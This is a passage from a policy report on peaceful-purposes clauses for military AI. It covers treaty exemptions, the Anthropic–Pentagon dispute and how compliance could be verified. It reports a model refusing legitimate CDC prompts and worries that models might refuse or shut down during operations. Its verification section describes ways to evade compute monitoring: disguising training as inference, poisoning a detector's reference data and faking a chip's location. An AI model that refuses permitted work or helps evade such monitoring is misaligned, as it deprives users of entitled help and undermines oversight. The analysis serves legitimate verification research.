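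A court is the best judge of what the clause means. The IAEA's Statute sends unresolved disputes about its interpretation to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties choose another method. Under INFCIRC/153, each side names one arbitrator, those two elect a third, and their decisions bind both sides. If a party hasn't named an arbitrator within 30 days of the request for arbitration, either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so a reluctant government can't stall the case by refusing to choose. But the arbitrators have no power over the Board's findings on diversion.

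An AI agreement could sensibly make the same division. Arbitrators could rule once on whether an army's plan for flood relief counts as military, and everyone could follow that ruling. They would be much less useful during a war, when the evidence is secret and a ruling may take years.

### How AI instruments treat defense

An exemption takes certain activities out of an agreement's scope, so no court or other body can judge them under that agreement. The main international instruments on AI all include an exemption for defense.

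The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when their public authorities use AI. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence". The organization's 1949 statute has the same limit, so the drafters had little choice. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Governments may therefore apply the convention to their intelligence services, but many will not.

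The European Union's AI Act is a law, not a treaty, but it binds 27 countries and many foreign companies that sell there. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. According to the act's preamble, a developer that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes must follow the act, but an army that uses a civilian system for defense does not have to. The exemption is a function test in the terms used earlier, because it depends on the system's purpose and expressly disregards who the user is.

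The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that both deal only with non-military uses, and that the UN clearly separates the governance of civilian and military AI. Military AI has its own meetings, including three days of informal exchanges that the assembly scheduled for Geneva in June 2026.

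The effect of these exemptions on a peaceful-purposes clause would depend on where the clause appeared. If diplomats added clause B to the Council of Europe convention without changing Article 3(4), that article would cancel the clause by exempting most of the military uses it bans, leaving largely civilian work that was already peaceful. Article 3(4) would also cancel clause C, since ranking targets is plainly a matter of national defense. To give either clause effect, diplomats would have to amend the exemption or write that the clause applies "notwithstanding Article 3(4)", and the Council of Europe's own statute would be an obstacle to both changes.

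A separate treaty would avoid the conflict, because an exemption leaves a subject unregulated without giving anyone a right to do what the treaty would otherwise forbid. France could obey both the AI Act in civilian life and clause C in its armed forces.

The parties to the separate treaty would still have to build most of the institutions they needed from scratch. The officials who enforce the AI Act have no power over an army's use of AI, and the UN panel could not advise on military uses without a new mandate. The panel's civilian work might help a little, since a finding that models can discover software flaws would also apply to military networks.

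### Submarine fuel and the nuclear inspectors

Nuclear safeguards have a narrower exemption, with reporting duties. The NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but not from powering warships with reactors. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023), when the IAEA's Board set up a committee to work out the standard inspection agreement, the director general's opening note already included language on leaving nuclear material in non-peaceful activities uninspected. The committee turned that language into paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153.

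A state that wants to use the paragraph must first tell the agency what it plans and make clear that the plan breaks no promise to use the material only peacefully. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for explosives while inspections are suspended. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections stop. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and of any exports. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

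The agency must agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it, so the exemption is largely self-judging in that respect.

No country had used the paragraph when Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021 that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil has been working on its own nuclear-powered submarine for decades. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, criticizes the exemption as a loophole. Australia is to receive sealed reactors with enough weapons-grade uranium for about 33 years at sea. Brazil reportedly plans to use uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which is harder to turn into a bomb, but it would have to refuel each submarine at least three times. In both cases, inspectors would lose track of the material for long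 periods. Rauf also fears that Japan and South Korea will follow, and notes that President Trump announced in October 2025 that South Korea would build nuclear submarines in Philadelphia.

Critics object to the process as much as to the principle. Australia asked for formal negotiations in March 2023, and in November 2025 Rauf reported that both countries were still in confidential talks with the agency. The agency's director general has promised to send the Australian arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", which does not guarantee a vote on whether to approve it. Rauf complains that the Board has had the subject on its agenda for more than four years without a technical report on what the paragraph means. China and Russia have objected too, though they are rivals of the countries involved.

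Australia has a reasonable defense. The treaty permits naval reactors, and the three governments have agreed that no nuclear material will move until the arrangement with the agency is in place. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make reactor fuel. Without plants that do this work, it would find it very hard to turn a sealed reactor core into a weapon. So the exemption may be tolerable for Australia but still set a bad precedent for a country that makes its own fuel.

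An AI agreement with clause C could use a similar rule. Clause C permits an army to plan its logistics with a frontier model, and no army would want foreign inspectors watching it do so. The government could declare that it was withdrawing 5,000 chips from monitoring for three years, pledge not to use them for any listed purpose, and keep the agency informed of the total. Clause B would not allow such a rule, since it permits no military use that a state could declare.

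The rule would be weaker for chips than for uranium. When a submarine's reactor comes back, inspectors can compare the fuel inside with the amount withdrawn, and missing uranium would be evidence of a breach. Inspectors could not tell from a returned chip what it had computed. Other states would learn from the declaration how much computing power an army had withdrawn, but not whether the army had used it to rank targets. Drafters could compensate by limiting how much computing power an army may withdraw. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets no limit on withdrawals, although the document limits some routine exemptions to one kilogram of plutonium or similar material in total.

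The paragraph also requires that the military use not conflict with an earlier promise of peaceful use, a condition worth copying. A country that received uranium under such a promise can't invoke the exemption to put it in a submarine. In an AI agreement, the same condition would let clause D remain in force alongside a general exemption. An army could run its own models without inspection, but not models from the joint laboratory.

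### Consultation and suspension

The mildest response to a suspected breach is consultation. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA and the state to consult, at the request of either, about any question of interpretation or application. This suits honest disagreements, and many disputes about AI would be honest because the line between peaceful and military use is so unclear. Consultation needs a specific question, a deadline and a further procedure if the talks fail. When the United States told India in 1970 that nuclear explosives were not a peaceful use, India stated its own view, and the exchange changed nothing.

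Suspension takes away something the state values. The IAEA can cut off aid, take back what it supplied and, if two thirds of the members voting agree, suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. The equivalent for AI would be to stop shipments of chips, close accounts on a company's servers, or shut the state out of a joint laboratory.

Cutting off AI services or chips after a breach works only if the state depends on the supplier and other suppliers cooperate. A supplier can close a military unit's account and leave a hospital's open. Restricting chips is harder, because chips already delivered keep running and stopping new shipments hurts civilian companies as well as the army. Suppliers cannot take back model weights that a state has already copied. The two leading AI powers would be the hardest to punish because both train their own models, though even American companies rely on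 Taiwan for most of their advanced chips.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes some researchers' proposals to build the power of suspension into the hardware. The parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them could halt another's development by withholding its key. Finke assumes in his own analysis that no such system exists, and so expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The keys seem better suited to limits on training than to a peaceful-purposes clause, because a government might let a rival switch off a civilian training run but would be very unlikely to let it switch off the computers that help track incoming missiles.

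Other parties can also suspend their own obligations. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state especially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. When one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as it can in disarmament, any of them may suspend its own performance. If one army began using frontier models to choose targets, its neighbors could lawfully do the same. Among equals, that threat is probably the strongest deterrent to a breach, and it requires no agency. But it works only if the neighbors find out about the breach, and carrying it out would end the restraint the clause was meant to secure.

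### Referral to the Security Council

When the IAEA's Board finds a state in non-compliance, the agency's Statute requires the Board to report the matter to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, as it did against Iran in December 2006, ten months after the Board reported the case.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. The five permanent members, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, are likely to be among the heaviest military users of frontier AI, and each could veto a resolution against itself or an ally. Referral would therefore work mainly against smaller states that no permanent member wanted to protect. A referral that ended in a veto might still embarrass the offender, because the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto since 2022.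 But the report would need enough public evidence to persuade governments that had not seen the secret intelligence behind it.

### Withdrawal

A state that finds the clause too restrictive may withdraw from the treaty. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that most of their termination rules cover states that want to withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose. If a treaty has no rule on withdrawal, withdrawal is generally not allowed under the Vienna Convention unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. War would seldom qualify, because states that sign a peaceful-purposes clause have surely considered the possibility of war.

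Finke argues that governments want a plausible way out of an AI agreement, because their view of the risks may change quickly, and that a strict rule without one makes them more likely to cheat. He would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. The NPT has a self-judging clause of this kind, which lets a state leave on three months' notice if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving at once, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has had little effect on North Korea's weapons program.

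For an agreement that limits training, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the parties could keep up with an outsider that had started to build one. Of 86 international agreements in a study he cites, a little over a quarter had shorter notice periods. His reasoning does not apply to a clause about use, because an army that already has the model and the computers could start ranking targets the day the clause ceased to bind it. Notice would still give other states time to negotiate or prepare their own systems, and a year would be better for that than four months, though a government at war might not wait for either.

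What a departing state takes with it may matter more than the length of the notice. Under INFCIRC/153, full inspections end when a state leaves the NPT. The IAEA's Statute is stricter about items the agency has supplied, because a member that leaves remains bound by its project agreements, including the pledge not to further any military purpose. The space station agreement also keeps its limits on shared technical data in force after a partner leaves, unless the parties agree otherwise. Clause D should do the same for the joint laboratory's models and every copy of them. The other members could do little to enforce the rule, since the former member would already have the files on its own computers, but its army could not lawfully use the models.

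## Learning from AI companies' restrictions on military use

No treaty limits how armies use frontier AI, but some AI companies have tried to do so by contract. Their terms are the closest thing to a practical test of the specimen clauses, though the comparison with a treaty is loose. The company is a private party, and the state it restricts is a customer that can buy elsewhere. The company can also change its general terms at any time, while a state that wants to amend a treaty needs other parties to agree. But the company has one advantage over a foreign government, which is that it can train its model to refuse some requests.

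### The broad bans of OpenAI, Meta and Google

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" use as well as weapons development. On 10 January the company published a new policy that dropped the ban on military use but still prohibited customers from developing or using weapons. OpenAI had in effect moved from something like clause B, which would cover an army's payroll office, to something closer to clause C. A spokesperson said that some national security work fitted the company's mission and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By December 2024 OpenAI was working with Anduril, an arms maker, on defenses against drones.

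OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers from using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, and requires the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. The approval requirement allows OpenAI to agree to separate terms with a government, so the public policy is a poor guide to what the Pentagon may do.

On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on Llama, Meta made an exception to its license's ban on military use. It opened its models to American defense and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Meta had probably been arranging these partnerships before the report, so the timing doesn't prove that the report led to the exception. Meta extended the exception to America's Five Eyes allies, and in September 2025 to several more European and Asian allies and to NATO and EU institutions.

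The military-use ban in Llama's license still applies to everyone else, so whether a military may use the model now depends on which country it belongs to. This makes the ban more like an export control than a peaceful-purposes clause. The ban is also least effective against the militaries it still covers, as ChatBIT showed.

Google's limit was narrower from the start. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google decided not to renew the contract. It pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge, which it hasn't restored, and promised instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of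 international law and human rights. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic started with a broad policy too, but loosened it for American defense and intelligence agencies. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin describes these terms in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon did not treat the two prohibitions as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

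The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's position now conflicted with department-wide policy.

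A military operation added to the mistrust. Press reports said American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the 3 January raid on Caracas that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports did not establish what the model had done. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. He said this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin's order notes that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the Pentagon took any action, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told it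 that the company did not object to the use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from military systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that invoking the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger to national security.

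Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 3 March, he signed formal determinations under two laws. Michael was still negotiating, and he emailed Amodei the following morning: "I think we are very close here."

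### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Congress and the courts already limit them, and voters can't remove a company's executives. A second, practical argument is that a commander needs to know a tool will work during an operation, which is less certain if the supplier reserves the right to object. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack would have little time to make that call.

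The government also worried about the next version of Claude, because Anthropic trains each one and outsiders can't easily tell what values or refusals the training has produced. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

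Anthropic replied that it knew its own product's weaknesses. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law was not written for. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the Pentagon makes military decisions and Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports a similar argument from the company's lawyer, who said the government can choose not to buy the model if it doesn't meet its needs.

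The company's two limits have different justifications. The limit on autonomous weapons is based mostly on a judgment about reliability, which the company is well placed to make about its own product and may revise as models improve. The limit on surveillance is based partly on a judgment that the law permits too much, and the government can fairly answer that Congress should decide that. But this answer is fully convincing only if Congress is likely to act before the technology is widely used. Neither side's argument about who should decide shows that the government needed to blacklist the company instead of ending its contracts.

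### The August and September rulings

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. In the first case, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The older law, section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with the company.

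Lin rejected the punishment, but her order does not give a company any right to keep both its limits and its contract. She described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He thought the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes his concern that overly constrained models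 might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion. As ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports, she did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

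The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin said more about the statements of Trump and Hegseth, which are hard to explain as a neutral judgment about software. The appeals court was more persuasive about new versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas remarked at the May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", so evidence that a company can't alter a model it has already delivered is of little use in judging the next one.

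Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to the request, noting that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law, and Lin's ruling against the other designation is in effect.

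### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The company said it had limits too: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language it published allowed the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control.

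After criticism from users and staff, the two sides added a sentence in early March stating that the system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The new wording is more restrictive than "all lawful purposes", but because it covers only intentional use, it doesn't address one of Anthropic's concerns, that a model might gather more than its user intended.

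To back up the contract's wording, OpenAI would run the models only on cloud servers, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. It also said the contract referred to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. In a leaked memo to employees, quoted in Lin's order, Amodei called the promised safety layer "safety theater". But he was a competitor who had just lost the business, and nobody outside the two organizations can readily check whether the safeguards work.

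xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February, according to press reports. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly adds that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a system is "not intended for" is weaker than a ban. It resembles the treaty rules on equipment "designed" for a forbidden use, which rarely catch a general-purpose product.

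Anthropic and OpenAI therefore differed mainly over what would happen when the Pentagon disagreed with them, and less over which uses they opposed. Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law and relied on its technical safeguards for further protection.

### Broad and narrow limits

Companies gave up the broadest bans as soon as they wanted military customers. A rule against all military use prevents a company from selling even a translation tool to an army hospital, so it is costly to keep and hard to defend. Narrower limits lasted longer. Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years, and Anthropic has kept its two prohibitions even though it told the court that the designations could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. This favors clause C over clause B. But the evidence is thin because it comes from four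 competing companies in one country, and Google eventually dropped its narrow pledge too.

A limit can also be so narrow that it allows most military uses of AI. Anthropic's terms apparently let an officer use Claude to propose targets, as long as a human decided whether to attack. Clause C would forbid that, so it is stricter than the limits the Pentagon refused.

The Pentagon rejected even narrow limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but it still would not let a supplier write those two prohibitions into the contract. A government may refuse to give up an option in writing even when it says it has no plans to use it, and a treaty negotiator would probably meet the same reluctance.

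Hegseth objected to a company having a veto, though, and a treaty wouldn't give a company one. The president would negotiate it and the Senate would have to consent, so the limits would come from the officials who the government itself argues should set them. The United States refused two limits from Anthropic, but that doesn't show it would refuse the same limits in an agreement with China that bound both countries. A treaty could also solve a commercial problem. A company that refuses a use today risks losing the contract to a rival that allows it, but a state bound by clause C couldn't escape the limit by changing suppliers.

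### "All lawful uses" as a standard

The all-lawful-uses standard has the same weakness as the non-aggressive reading, because it prohibits only what existing law already prohibits. If an army may lawfully do something without AI, it may usually do it with AI. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon can change the policy on its own.

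A lawful-use term also leaves the customer to decide what is lawful, at least at first. Government lawyers may make that judgment conscientiously, but their opinions on military and intelligence work are often secret, and a supplier that would object to a use may never learn of it. In practice, the term can work much like a self-judging clause.

Drafters could take advantage of the term's reference to the law in general, because new law changes what the term permits without anyone renegotiating the contract. If the United States joined a treaty containing clause C and made it binding in domestic law, ranking targets with a frontier model would no longer be a lawful use under any of these contracts. Companies would then have a legal reason to refuse such work, and the Pentagon could not call their refusal a private veto.

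The words "binding at home" matter because American courts do not automatically apply every treaty as domestic law, and some treaties need an act of Congress first. An AI agreement should require each party to ban the listed uses in its own law and to state the ban in its contracts with AI suppliers. Contracts that apply the law as it stood at signing, as OpenAI says its contract does for some rules, protect against later loosening but might not cover limits added by a later treaty. They should keep the old limits as a minimum and add any new ones.

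### Who can see what happens on a classified network

Anthropic could not monitor how the Pentagon used Claude. Lin's order describes Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon as purely contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to a classified system, it could not read users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for government, recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitoring software could not block anything.

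If an analyst had used Claude to build files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a contractor, an official or a newspaper. Asking a contractor was one of the few ways the company could find out how Claude was being used, but in the dispute over the Caracas raid, the Pentagon cited an executive's question to a contractor as grounds for distrust.

Even without any view of the network, a company can keep some control by training its model to refuse certain requests. But the model may also refuse legitimate ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model trained to refuse targeting might likewise refuse to help an army doctor describe a gunshot wound. The appeals court also feared that a model might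 refuse requests in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, so they would probably discover a firm refusal and might reject the model because of it.

OpenAI's arrangement should reveal more, because its safety software runs alongside the model and its cleared employees may see some of the traffic. Those employees still work for a company that wants to keep the military as a customer. They might be able to stop misuse or complain about it through official channels, but they could not lawfully report classified details to a foreign government.

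Treaty partners would be in a worse position than either company because they would have no contract with the army, no role in training its model and no cleared staff on its network. The most useful evidence would be records such as Claude Gov's risk scores, which the military already holds and would have strong reason not to share.

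## Checking whether the clause is obeyed

Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether parties comply. For AI, this requires finding out where the computing power is, what its owners are training, and what people use the finished models for. Studies from the past two years describe workable ways to find large data centers and promising ways to detect training. They offer much less help in checking how people use a model, which is what a peaceful-purposes clause regulates.

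### Where the chips are

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to the buildings that house them, partly because it looked only for large sites.

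New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also estimate a chip's rough location by timing its replies to servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. That method fails if somebody extracts the chip's private key and uses it to fake the location.

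Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. This is a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried hard to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

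These limits may be tolerable for an agreement about training frontier models, but a peaceful-purposes clause would have to cover much smaller sites. Satellites can reliably find only sites about 600 times as large as the 16-chip cluster that could serve an army's planning cell. The portable containers that the Pentagon wants for its troops would be just as hard to spot.

### What the chips are doing

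Once inspectors have found a chip, they can learn something about what it is running from the current it draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second stretches. The chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including idling. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip produces a distinctive electrical pattern when it updates the model's weights.

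Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise mixed small, brief weight updates into ordinary inference. Software trained only on other disguises detected it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the update itself raised this to at least 98%. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests software that learns the electrical pattern of the work an operator has declared, rather than that of forbidden work, and raises an alarm at anything else. In a day's recording, it caught all 188 usable episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator who secretly ran training while the inspector recorded the permitted work could keep the system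 from detecting training later. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to a reference set of 340 was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The study also used a single chip and a small model, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in a full data center.

Measuring power for a whole building is less reliable. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five loads that were not training all scored as training, including an inference service whose requests arrived in regular bursts. Recording a whole site's data traffic might be a better check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector store a time-stamped digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The proposal leaves open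 which jobs a treaty should allow.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides trusted to run tests on secret material. The report assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that treaties might have to cover it, so it looks for methods compatible with military secrecy.

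### What people ask the model to do

Generating a logistics estimate and generating a target list are both inference, so a probe that reliably separated inference from training could not tell an army depot from a bombing planner or a student writing an essay. More revealing measurements may be possible. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active as it worked. But no army would knowingly let a rival install a device that could do this in its headquarters, because it would be a wiretap.

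Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest writing a limit on military models as a limit on data, such as a ban on training with weapons data. Inspectors could then test the training data without judging anyone's intentions. This would catch a model that an army had fine-tuned on targeting records, but it would miss an ordinary commercial model given the same records in a request, unless the rule covered requests too.

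Baker and colleagues examine methods for checking projects that use thousands of chips for months, but they warn that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. They think only two of their six groups of methods might also work for small-scale use: security features built into the chips, and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Both have serious unsolved technical problems. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" even after five years' work.

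The IAEA has long checked that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear program. These tools cover information that the state reports, that the agency's inspectors collect, or that comes from elsewhere, such as the press or other governments. Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each tool, both for developing models and for computing hardware, and then considered how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether it needed several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start.

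Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail. A database of public information about AI rates "high" for feasibility, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's nuclear equivalent gathers news, official publications and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. Voluntary reporting by AI companies rates "medium", since companies already publish some information about their models. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data center rate "low", because no international body has the power to demand them.

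These ratings measure how easily somebody could adopt a tool, not how well it would reveal military use. A complete hardware list would not show what the hardware was used for. The public database might be more useful for a peaceful-purposes clause than for a limit on training, because armies advertise some of what they buy. It could collect documents such as the Chinese tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, although an army could stop publishing them once it knew that inspectors were reading them.

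Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing the three streams. A state that lies in its declaration has to make the lie match what inspectors measure and what outsiders report. In nuclear inspections, this comparison can expose a forbidden purpose indirectly. A state that diverts uranium leaves a gap in its accounts, and the agency can also take environmental samples, one of the methods listed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Traces of highly enriched uranium on a wall are hard to explain if a plant supposedly makes only reactor fuel, but ranking targets leaves no comparable physical trace on a chip.

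### Why proposals count computing

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four set numerical limits on the amount of computation or processing speed, and none of these limits depends on whether the user is military or civilian. The other four concentrate on methods and don't specify limits.

Verification proposals, like the draft treaties, mostly aim to prevent dangerous new models, and inspectors can count the chips needed to train them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. A model's purpose is even harder to inspect, since two users can use identical capabilities for different purposes.

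Even nuclear inspectors have trouble verifying purpose. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage writes that large-scale enrichment is easier to verify than a government's decision to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. He calls this the "last mile" problem. A state that decides to build a bomb still needs time to build it, so others have a chance to notice and react. But Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or seconds. For example, a military could switch a model from processing supply orders to selecting targets in about the time it takes to type the request.

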